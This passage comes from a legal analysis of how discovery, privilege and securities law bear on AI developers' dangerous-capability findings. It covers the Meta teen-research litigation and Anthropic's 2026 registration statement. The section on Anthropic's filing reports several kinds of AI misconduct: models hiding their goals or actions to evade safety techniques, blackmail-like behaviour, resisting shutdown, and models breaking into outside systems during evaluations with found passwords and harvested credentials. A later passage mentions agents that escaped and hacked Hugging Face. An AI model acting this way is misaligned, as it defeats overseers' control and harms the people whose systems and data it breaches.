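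The same plaintiff would have more trouble getting the developer's hacking tests, or its results for a model still in training. Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* records a December 2024 dispute in which authors suing over copyright asked for documents about models OpenAI was still developing. OpenAI objected that the documents were irrelevant and would be burdensome to produce. Withheld findings about unreleased models are therefore among the hardest for a plaintiff to get, unless the claim concerns the developer's whole programme, as the nonprofits' suit of November 2026 does.

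Judges have been willing to order extensive discovery from AI companies. In the newspapers' case, OpenAI offered to search for the relevant ChatGPT conversations and produce only those, but Wang ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she thought removing those details, together with a confidentiality order, answered the company's privacy objection. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her refusal of OpenAI's offer, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The National Law Review notes that he distinguished ChatGPT's users from people whose phones had been tapped, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications".

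Material that one plaintiff obtains can also reach plaintiffs in other cases. In a December 2025 brief, OpenAI (2025) objected to another order requiring it to give the same 20 million conversations to the plaintiffs in a class action. A developer that gives its report on step X to one victim's family should expect the next family to request that specific report.

### Why most internal testing is not privileged

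Privilege is a legal right to keep certain communications out of discovery. The best-known kind covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), lawyers for a drug company had asked its managers about payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities wanted the answers. The Supreme Court held that the answers were privileged but the facts in them were not, so the government could still question the managers itself.

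Attorney-client privilege protects an email in which a tester asks the company's lawyer whether it must disclose a test result. It doesn't protect the result itself, and telling a lawyer about the test doesn't excuse the tester from describing it under oath. Copying a lawyer into a technical discussion doesn't make the discussion privileged unless someone in it is seeking legal advice. If the two sides disagree about whether a document is privileged, a judge can read it in private before deciding, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Discovery Order* records in a copyright case against Meta.

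A second protection, called work product, covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. It doesn't cover routine evaluations, because developers would run them even if nobody ever sued, to decide whether they can release a model and which safeguards to add. An investigation that lawyers direct after an attack is more likely to be protected, although the other side can still get the factual parts if it substantially needs them and has no other reasonable way to get the information.

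A company can't always keep a report secret by having its lawyers commission it. In 2019 a hacker took data on about 100 million people in the United States from the bank Capital One. The bank's outside law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate, and Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers. But Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for much the same work, and at first paid for the investigation from a budget for business expenses. It also gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to customers' lawyers, because it found that Mandiant would have written something very similar without a lawsuit.

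An AI developer that sent its usual biology tests through a law firm would have the same difficulty. It could probably protect a separate analysis of the legal risks by asking its lawyers to write it and restricting who sees it. But its engineers would still need the technical results to build safeguards, and the version they used would be open to discovery.

#### Self-critical analysis

Companies have also asked courts to protect candid reviews of their own failings. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge in Washington refused to let a malpractice plaintiff see the minutes of meetings where hospital staff had reviewed a patient's care. He thought doctors would stop criticising each other's work if lawyers could read what they said. Other companies then argued for a general privilege of "self-critical analysis", which would closely fit a dangerous-capability evaluation.

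Courts have mostly refused to create a privilege that would let companies withhold their internal reviews in lawsuits. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured crew member wanted the minutes of a ship's safety committee. The federal appeals court for California and other western states ordered the company to produce them, reasoning that companies have other strong reasons to hold routine safety reviews and would rarely stop because the records might have to be disclosed in a lawsuit. In *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), a California appeals court refused to protect a company's internal reviews of its hiring practices, because under state law only the legislature can create a privilege.

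The *Dowling* court's reasoning is less convincing for AI developers than for shipping companies. A shipping company that stops holding safety meetings will have more accidents and pay for them, but a developer that never runs an uplift trial may suffer no consequence, and under the models of avoided testing described earlier, it has little reason to want the answer. That is an argument for a privilege, but the legislature would have to weigh it against the loss to victims, who might have no other evidence of what the developer knew.

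### How documents leave the case file

The public doesn't see most of what the parties exchange. Early in a case, the judge usually signs a protective order that forbids them to share confidential documents and may allow only the lawyers to read trade secrets. If the parties settle at this stage, a finding the plaintiff has learned about can remain unknown to everyone else, including the developer's customers and the government.

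A document is harder to keep secret once a party files it with the court or shows it to a jury. The public has a general right to read court records, so a company that wants a filed document kept secret has to ask the judge to seal it. Federal courts in California require "compelling reasons" to seal a filing that bears closely on the merits of the case. Protecting trade secrets can be such a reason, but avoiding embarrassment or further lawsuits cannot.

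#### The Tumbler Ridge order

On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in San Francisco, applied this test to OpenAI in *In re Tumbler Ridge Shooting Litigation*. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. Survivors, victims' families and the government of British Columbia sued OpenAI for negligence, and the company tried to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Corley ordered their release on December 8, with narrow exceptions.

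Corley called a "blanket" request to seal especially inappropriate because the press had already reported much of the material. She also rejected OpenAI's more specific arguments. The company cited an ongoing police investigation, but the police had not asked her to seal anything. It also cited the province's privacy law, but no one from the province had claimed a privacy interest, and the provincial government opposed sealing. OpenAI did not show that a federal statute on stored communications applied to ChatGPT.

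The judge agreed to the plaintiffs' request to redact what the order called "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives and other weapons. The two sides then had 14 days to discuss a narrow proposal for filing those conversations under seal. A judge could treat an evaluation of a model's biological-weapons capabilities similarly, releasing the finding that the model helped novices but redacting the specific step it helped with. A developer that says it withheld a whole report for security reasons would have to explain why such a redaction wasn't enough.

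OpenAI's systems had flagged the killer, and the company banned her account in June 2025 without alerting the police. She then opened another. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes allegations that executives were protecting the company's reputation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it was "completely untrue" that public relations played any part in such decisions. Besides the conversations, the plaintiffs could use discovery to obtain internal messages from that month, which could help settle this dispute. The finding concerned a user rather than a model's capabilities, but it raises the same question of what the company did with a warning it kept to itself.

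#### Other routes to disclosure

Outsiders can also ask a court to open its files. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in Georgia, a law clinic at New York University asked the court to unseal records it had sealed five months earlier. The court granted the request in its *Order Unsealing Records* (2025), noting that neither side had opposed it. Once the parties no longer care much about a dispute, a journalist or researcher may be the only one who still wants the documents.

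Some documents become public by mistake. Canadian Lawyer describes an Ontario case in which an affidavit about OpenAI remained in full in the public court file after the judge had given reasons for sealing, because nobody had yet entered the sealing order. Lawyers in a separate class action in British Columbia obtained a copy and later tried to use it.

Lawsuits can expose very private documents, as *Musk v. OpenAI* did. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued in 2024 over its move away from its nonprofit structure. In a deposition in October 2025, OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, described a 52-page memo in which he had accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, of a pattern of lying. Sutskever had sent it to board members in 2023 as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, but lawyers had a copy and questioned him about it. A few months later, the judge quoted from the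 private notes of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, when she sent the case to a jury. Neither document was a dangerous-capability finding, but a lawsuit could also expose a private message in which a tester calls the official summary too reassuring.

### Meta's research on young users

No jury has yet seen a hidden evaluation of a model's dangerous capabilities. The closest comparison is Meta, which studied how Instagram and Facebook affected teenagers and has spent years in court over what it did with the results.

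Frances Haugen, then a Meta employee, copied thousands of internal documents and gave them to the Wall Street Journal in 2021. According to one slide, Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had such problems, a significant correction that reached readers after they had seen the slide. Families, school districts and states then sued and obtained many more documents through discovery.

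One of the most damaging disclosures concerned a 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury. According to the school districts suing Meta, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the project instead of publishing the result. One employee compared this to tobacco companies keeping quiet about cigarettes. Meta said it had stopped because the study's method was flawed. This is plausible, since people who knew they were in the study may have expected to feel better without Facebook. But Meta's explanation would have been easier to believe if it had published the study with its criticisms of the method.

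#### What the lawyers told the researchers

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law. Meta handed over documents that included four sets of messages between its researchers. The messages were dated between November 2022 and July 2023 and described advice from the company's lawyers. After the District pointed them out, Meta demanded them back as privileged. On October 23, 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams ruled in *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* that Meta could not take them back.

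She rejected two of the District's arguments. She found that Meta had not lost the privilege by describing the documents poorly in its list of privileged material. She also found that Meta had not given up the privilege when its head of global affairs denied in a 2021 interview that the company commissioned research and then hid it. That statement revealed no legal advice, and Meta hadn't made it to gain an advantage in court. By this reasoning, an AI company can tell the public that it is open about its tests without losing the privilege for its lawyers' advice about them.

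The District won on its third argument, the crime-fraud exception. A client that uses a lawyer's advice to commit a crime or fraud can't keep that advice secret, and in the District the exception also covers some other serious misconduct. In two of the four documents, researchers passed on advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them. A third document described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. Williams noted that the lawyers had used words such as "remove", "block" and "limit" while Meta already faced related lawsuits. She stressed in a footnote that she had found only probable cause and had not decided whether Meta committed any misconduct.

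Meta called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. The day after the ruling, plaintiffs in the federal litigation in California said that Meta should face sanctions, according to Atkins (2025) in *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Alleged Atty-Advice Fraud*. Williams later refused to reconsider the ruling and accused Meta of "sleight of hand" in describing the messages, Curley (2026) reports in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*.

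Two California judges later reached the opposite conclusion about the same four documents. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reported the first ruling, by the federal court, in January 2026. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the Chamber and NetChoice wrote in support of Meta, quotes from both rulings. The federal judge had sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had declined to consider, and found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The state judge in Los Angeles held that advice about the direction of research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it is privileged, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

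The federal judge confirmed this approach in May. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that he ordered Meta to produce more versions of a slide deck that its lawyers had wanted changed, but left the lawyers' messages privileged. In Washington, Meta asked the appeals court to overturn Williams's orders and lost on July 16. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the court said Meta could win only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion. Because that standard is very hard to meet, the decision doesn't establish that she was right and the California judges wrong.

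The California rulings matter more to AI developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. They give a developer much more protection for avoiding a finding than for hiding one. A plaintiff can compare two drafts of a report and show the jury that a sentence about step X is missing from the later one. The plaintiff can also prove that a study never took place, but if a lawyer advised against the study because of what it might reveal, that advice stays secret.

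#### What the evidence cost Meta

New Mexico's case against Meta reached a jury first, and in March 2026 jurors found that Meta had knowingly damaged the mental health of children and had hidden what it knew about adults sexually exploiting them through its services. Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that the jury imposed $375 million in penalties and that the judge added $567 million in August, mostly for treatment services. Meta said it would appeal. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that the day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child.

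A larger trial opened in Oakland on August 18. Law360's *'Profits Won'* reports that a lawyer for the states told jurors Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to young people, while Meta called its safety practices the best in the industry. Jurors also heard about the lawyers' edits, despite the fight over privilege. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, was asked about documents showing that lawyers had changed a report on teenagers' safety. He said "I'm not trying to encourage my team to hide anything," according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*.

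Eight days into the trial, Meta agreed to settle with 51 states and territories. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026), Meta would pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large social media companies adopt similar protections for young users. The proposed terms also include an independent auditor and a ban on misleading statements about safety features, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

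EPIC says the states relied heavily on internal research and messages obtained through discovery. Nobody can say how much of Meta's $12.1 billion payment is due to that evidence, since the states also accused the company of collecting children's data illegally and designing its products to be addictive. The New Mexico verdict is better evidence of what concealment costs, because the jurors made a finding on concealment. But the full $942 million was less than 2% of Meta's profit for 2025, and the company's shares fell by less than half a percent after the judge's ruling.

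#### Whether Meta did less research afterwards

Mark Zuckerberg warned in 2021, after Haugen's leak, that attacking companies for studying their effects on people would teach them that it is safer not to study them. Some evidence suggests that Meta acted on this lesson. The messages in the District's case describe lawyers trying to block or redesign studies. In September 2025, former employees told the US Senate that lawyers had begun to screen and restrict research on children who used Meta's virtual-reality headsets. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to these products since 2022, including some on young people's safety.

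Both accounts could be accurate. A company can approve many studies and still avoid the few questions most likely to have damaging answers, and a count of studies wouldn't reveal this. Outsiders also have no comparable figure for the years before the leak. The evidence supports the claim that litigation changed which studies Meta ran and how researchers wrote about them, but it is too weak to show that the total amount of research fell.

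Meta ended Project Mercury in 2020, before the leak and the main wave of lawsuits. According to the school districts, people inside the company dismissed the result as a product of Meta's bad press. If the districts are right, fear of the public's reaction was enough to stop the research, and protection from discovery would not have kept it going.

### Findings that nobody writes down

Lawyers often advise employees to be careful about what they put in writing. The Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice defend this advice as ordinary legal work, citing a guide for company lawyers on how to avoid creating "the Internal Document from Hell". Much of the guide's advice is sensible. An engineer who writes "this is negligence" in a message is giving a legal opinion without legal training, and a jury may mistake one person's guess for the company's conclusion. A tester who writes "the model will get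 people killed" after one alarming answer creates the same problem.

But the same advice can remove information that the company needs. If testers learn to write "further work may be useful" when they mean that the model helped novices with a particular step, the executives who approve the release may not understand the danger. Such advice also eliminates less evidence than it might appear to. Automated tests leave logs, although the judgement of what the scores mean is most likely to go unrecorded. A plaintiff can also question the people who ran the tests. Federal rules let a plaintiff name a subject, such as tests of the model's skill in biology, and require the company to send a witness prepared to answer questions about it.

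Two judges have criticized Google for deleting internal records or avoiding creating them. For years, many of its employees' internal chats disappeared after 24 hours by default, and Google relied on individual employees to save the relevant ones. In a case brought by the games company Epic over Google's app store, a federal judge found in 2023 that Google had failed in its duty to preserve these chats. He told jurors they could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google, and they found for Epic. In the government's case over Google's search engine, another judge wrote in 2024 that he was "taken aback" by the lengths to which Google had gone to avoid a paper trail, but he imposed no sanction because doing so wouldn't have changed his decision.

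Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), the penalty for losing electronic records depends mainly on intent. If a company failed to take reasonable steps to keep them and the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume the lost records were unfavorable to the company, or decide the case against it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. A developer that never recorded its judgement about step X usually faces none of these penalties, because the duty to keep records covers only those that already exist.

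### Publishing early or being found out later

A finding costs a developer different things depending on how it comes out.

| | Published with the model | Found later in the files |
|---|---|---|
| First description | The developer's, with its hedges and safeguards | The plaintiff's, with the most damaging lines |
| When the developer pays | At once, even if no harm follows | Often years later, if someone sues and gets as far as discovery |
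| Proof of knowledge | From the date of the card | From the date of the first draft or message |
| Charge of concealment | Hard to sustain | Easy to make, and a jury may punish it |

Once a developer is in court, a finding exposed through discovery usually hurts it more than one it had published. But when deciding whether to publish, the developer also has to consider how likely it is to end up in court. Suppose that publishing a finding costs it 5 in lost sales and trouble with regulators. If someone is later harmed, the developer will pay 40 if it published the finding, 100 if it hid the finding and discovery exposes it, and 20 if the finding stays hidden.

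If the chance of harm is 10%, the developer's expected loss from publishing is 5 plus a tenth of 40, or 9. The expected loss from withholding is 2 if the finding is certain to stay hidden and 10 if discovery is certain to expose it, so withholding is better for the developer unless the chance of exposure is above about 88%. If the chance of harm rises to 30%, publishing becomes better once the chance of exposure passes 46%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a limitation of discovery as a deterrent. Discovery can hurt a developer only after something has gone wrong, so it does least to encourage publication where harm is unlikely, even if that harm would be catastrophic.

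Meta was in a much worse position to take this gamble, because some of its millions of teenage users were bound to come to harm and sue. Findings about self-harm or emotional dependence put an AI developer in much the same position. A finding about biological weapons doesn't, because an attack may never happen, and without one there may be no plaintiff to request the report.

Delay weakens the deterrent further. Meta ended Project Mercury in 2020, but the school districts' account of it did not become public until November 2025, and the settlement with the states spreads the payments over ten years. AI developers replace their models within months, so by the time a court unseals a finding about a model, the company may have stopped selling that model and the people who decided to withhold the finding may have left.

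## What securities law requires of a company that knows of a danger

A company that sells shares has to tell buyers certain things by the day of the sale, even if its products have not yet harmed anyone. Investors may therefore have a claim much earlier than victims of an attack, who can't sue until it has happened. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its lawyers had to decide what to tell investors about the dangers of its models.

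A US company has no general duty to tell investors everything important that it knows. The Supreme Court wrote in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading". A developer that learns its model gives novices substantial help with a dangerous task doesn't have to announce this immediately just because shareholders would want to know.

### The duties that do exist

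A company takes on a duty to disclose when it files certain documents, chooses to speak, or trades in its own shares. Before it first sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. Most of this document is the prospectus, which goes to investors. Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires the company to list its risk factors, the material facts that make the investment speculative or risky, and discourages warnings that any company could give. Item 303 requires managers to discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect the company's results. It probably covers a developer's expectation that its next model will cross a capability threshold, if the required safeguards would noticeably reduce the developer's income.

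Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement, on the day it took effect, contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or was careless. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company cannot.

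Rule 10b-5 forbids misleading statements in connection with any purchase or sale of shares, so it can cover interviews, blog posts and system cards as well as filings. But a shareholder who sues under it must prove that the company intended to deceive or was extremely reckless. Courts have also based insider trading law on this rule. A developer can often lawfully keep a bad evaluation to itself, but if the result is material, executives who know of it can't trade the company's shares until it is public.

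### Materiality

These duties cover only material facts. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. *Basic* concerned a manufacturer that had publicly denied merger talks while it was holding them. The talks might have come to nothing, so the Court said the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both how likely it is and how large its effect would be.

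Suppose a finding implies a 0.1% chance of an event that would destroy a company worth $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion. That company size is realistic, since Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) calculates that the price range valued Anthropic's outstanding shares at between $916 billion and $1.02 trillion.

A billion dollars is a large sum but only 0.1% of the company's value, or about 8 cents on an $83 share. To decide whether a fact is material, judges ask whether it would have significantly changed the total mix of information that investors already had, rather than multiplying the probability of a loss by its size. If everyone knows that AI carries some risk of disaster, another general statement of that risk adds little, but a test result that raises the estimate from 0.1% to 0.5% might significantly change the mix. A strict formula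 would be hard to apply because nobody has a reliable figure for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and in this example an estimate ten times higher would be just as easy to defend. It would also make almost any remote risk of ruin material, and the Court has warned against burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

The Court has also refused to require statistical proof. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), a company that sold a cold remedy had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and so could not be material. The Court unanimously disagreed because doctors and regulators act on weaker evidence. An AI developer would face the same difficulty if it dismissed a worrying uplift trial for having only eight to ten people per group.

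Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, so the magnitude of a disaster has an upper limit for them that it doesn't have for the public. An accident that kills a thousand people counts the same in the calculation as one that kills a million if either would bankrupt the company. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that the rules rest on the assumption that the worst outcome is financial, and that a warning about human extinction is therefore either the most material risk factor ever filed or "a category error".

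Dangerous-capability findings may more often be material because they could delay a launch than because they could lead to a catastrophe. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17.0 billion, or $5.7 billion a month. If a finding has an even chance of delaying a launch and costing the company a third of one month's revenue, the expected loss of revenue is about $0.9 billion. That is close to the figure for the catastrophe and much easier to estimate.

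### "Our models could be misused"

Almost every AI developer could truthfully tell investors that its models could be misused. That statement can still mislead them, depending on what the company knows and what else it has told them.

In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that pure silence doesn't break Rule 10b-5, even if another rule required disclosure, but that a half-truth does. The Court compared silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to his telling them that he had dessert. Macquarie owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil, and its filings did not discuss a coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel. When it later announced that customers were renting less storage, its shares fell by 41%. Investors argued that Item 303 had required Macquarie to discuss the limit and that its silence therefore broke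 Rule 10b-5.

The Court also noted that Section 11, unlike Rule 10b-5, expressly covers facts that a company was required to state but left out. A developer therefore faces more legal risk if it omits a material danger from a registration statement than from a later annual report. The SEC can still act over an omission in the annual report, but shareholders can't sue under Rule 10b-5 over the silence alone.

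A company can also mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has materialised. In March 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. According to the shareholders' complaint, an internal memo warned executives that disclosing this would attract regulators. Google's parent, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the federal appeals court for California and other western states applied this principle and let the shareholders sue. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

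The same court extended this reasoning in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned that others could misuse its users' data, although it already knew the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The court let the claim proceed even though Facebook didn't yet know the episode would hurt its business. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling on it, so the decision still binds the federal courts where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

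Both cases concern events, whereas a test result shows what a model can do. Whether a warning about that capability is misleading can depend on its wording. If testers find that a model would help novices carry out an attack, but nobody has yet used it for one, "our models could be misused" is still accurate, but "future models could develop dangerous capabilities" would be misleading because the present model already has them.

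Developers often state their conclusions as beliefs. In *Omnicare* (2015), a supplier of medicines to nursing homes had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. A developer that writes "we believe our safeguards are effective" could therefore mislead investors if it omits that its own testers got past those safeguards the week before.

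Since 1995, a statutory safe harbour has shielded listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings, where investors have no earlier forecasts to check and sellers have a strong motive to exaggerate. Courts may still excuse a forecast in an initial public offering if it came with specific warnings.

| Statement to investors | What the company knows | Legal position |
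|---|---|---|
| "Our models could be misused" | Only that misuse is conceivable | Accurate, though Item 105 discourages warnings this general |
| "Our models could be misused" | Tests show substantial help with step X | Possibly a half-truth; in a registration statement, perhaps also an omitted risk factor |
| "Our models could be misused" | Someone has already used one in an attack | Probably misleading under *Alphabet* and *Facebook* |
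| "We believe our safeguards are effective" | Testers recently got past them | Probably misleading under *Omnicare* |
| "We expect safeguards to keep pace with our models" | Safeguards are falling behind | Risky anywhere, and outside the safe harbour in an initial offering |

### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on June 1, 2026 and published the statement on October 26. It filed amendments on November 2, 10 and 17. The statement took effect on November 18, when Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share, above the range in the previous day's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). By the time the offering closed on November 20, investors had paid about $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion shares, according to Anthropic (2026).

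Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's original IPO filing, according to the Associated Press report *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Besides the dangers of AI, Anthropic wrote about losing large customers and running short of computing power. It also wrote that its views on safety could provoke politicians, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

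#### Catastrophic risk

In its SEC filing, Anthropic reported concerns that advanced AI without suitable safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused or weaponised it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. It wrote that these concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", as well as by regulators and others in the industry (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). This wording stops short of endorsing the concerns.

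Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, criticises this as a brief mention, in the passive voice, by a company that wants to sound as normal as possible, and thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. At 10%, the expected loss for a $1 trillion company would be $100 billion, a hundred times the expected loss in the earlier example.

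A lawsuit over the cautious wording would still be hard to win. Amodei's estimate is public, so it was already part of the total mix of information available to investors. It is also an opinion about AI in general rather than a measurement of Anthropic's products. Investors paid more than the top of the price range anyway. They may think Amodei is wrong, or they may see no point in discounting a share for an event that would also destroy everything else they own.

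An employee's view can cause a similar problem. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that before Anthropic published the filing, one of its researchers resigned with a warning about the industry, and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. The State of AI pointed out that if Anthropic understated the risk, its current head of alignment research would be on record contradicting it. The phrase "within our organization" reduces that exposure because Anthropic can no longer be accused of hiding its own staff's worries.

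#### Weapons and safeguards

Anthropic was more direct about what its models can already do. It wrote that its strongest models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people who want to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons, and that it expects the same of later models. It conceded that its safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". A lawyer who had read *Alphabet* and *Facebook* would choose this wording, because writing only that the safeguards "may be circumvented" could have been misleading when Anthropic knew they already had been.

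The system card for Mythos 5.1 makes much the same concession about weapons, but supports it with test scores, experts' ratings and a judgement on each threshold. The sentence in the filing contains no score, threshold or model name. The warnings that Ortutay and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, picked out for the Associated Press and Axios don't include test scores either. However, the filing is blunter than the heavily hedged technical part of the card.

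#### Concealment by models

Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly get around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their goals or actions, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Nolan also quotes a warning about the models' growing role at Anthropic, where they write much of the code and do part of the safety research. A misaligned model could weaken that research or introduce flaws into the training of its successors. Mills adds that Anthropic said AI models, including its own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down.

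These admissions affect how much an investor can rely on Anthropic's other reassurances. If a company says that a model passed its safety tests but omits that such tests are becoming less reliable, its statement could be a half-truth.

#### Incidents and insurance

The most specific passages describe past incidents. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one case, a model used a password it found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

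A precise count like this has to stay correct until the registration statement takes effect. The complaint that Platkin LLP filed for four nonprofits on November 12 cites reports that several developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of incidents in which their models acted without human intervention. If Anthropic had learned by November 18 of more break-ins during its own evaluations and left the number at four, the count in its registration statement would have been false, and the law is strictest about statements in that document.

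The October version already included the insurance warning that the nonprofits quoted. The warning is useful to investors because it means shareholders could bear the loss from a catastrophic incident themselves.

#### A threshold that Anthropic expected to cross

In the first amendment, on November 2, Anthropic added that internal estimates and its expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo found this statement, which is hard to call boilerplate, in the risk factors, alongside new financial results.

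The definition appears to match the threshold for automated research that Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 has not crossed. One week after the amendment, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and concluded that it had not crossed the threshold either. That conclusion is compatible with the amendment, since "imminently" means not yet. But an investor who read the amendment also learned that Anthropic expected to reach the threshold soon, which the conclusion alone would not have disclosed.

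Securities law may be partly responsible for this, because a company takes a legal risk if it expects such a change but describes it as a distant possibility. Anthropic might also have added the statement just because its estimates had changed. The SEC normally waits at least 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect before publishing its correspondence with the company, so the public may learn as early as mid-December whether SEC staff had asked for the statement.

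### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026. According to Ortutay, its risk factors filled 38 of more than 250 pages, or about 15%, compared with 28% for Anthropic. Four months after SpaceX's offering, Mills called Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes". If Mills is right, SpaceX did not give investors a comparable warning about humanity's survival, although it develops the same kind of AI.

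The difference doesn't show that SpaceX broke the law. SpaceX also launches rockets and runs a satellite internet service, so a setback that ruined its AI business might not ruin the company. The same dangerous-capability finding can therefore be material at a company that sells little except AI and immaterial at a larger or more varied one. This reasoning works for a delayed AI launch or a blocked feature, but it is less convincing for a catastrophe, since victims of a biological attack could seek compensation from all of SpaceX's businesses.

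xAI's card for Grok 4 was late and brief, while Anthropic has published long cards with detailed judgements. The same rules applied to both companies' offerings, and Anthropic also wrote the longer warning in its prospectus. A company that has discussed catastrophe in public for years would find it awkward to leave the subject out of its prospectus, whereas one that has published little has fewer earlier statements that the prospectus must match.

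The law firms Cooley and Wachtell are working on OpenAI's own listing, according to Semafor. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* treats Anthropic's filing as a model for later offerings. OpenAI's lawyers could copy the general warnings almost word for word, but they would have to write their own account of Astra's Critical rating and of the agents that escaped and hacked Hugging Face.

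### System cards during an offering

A company about to sell shares also has to be careful not to say too much. Before it publicly files a registration statement, it generally can't offer the shares to the public. Between filing and the date the statement takes effect, it can make written offers only in a prospectus that meets the SEC's rules. Regulators count publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. If a company breaks these rules, the SEC can delay the offering and buyers may be able to demand their money back. In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders just before the company's offering, and Google reprinted the whole interview in its prospectus.

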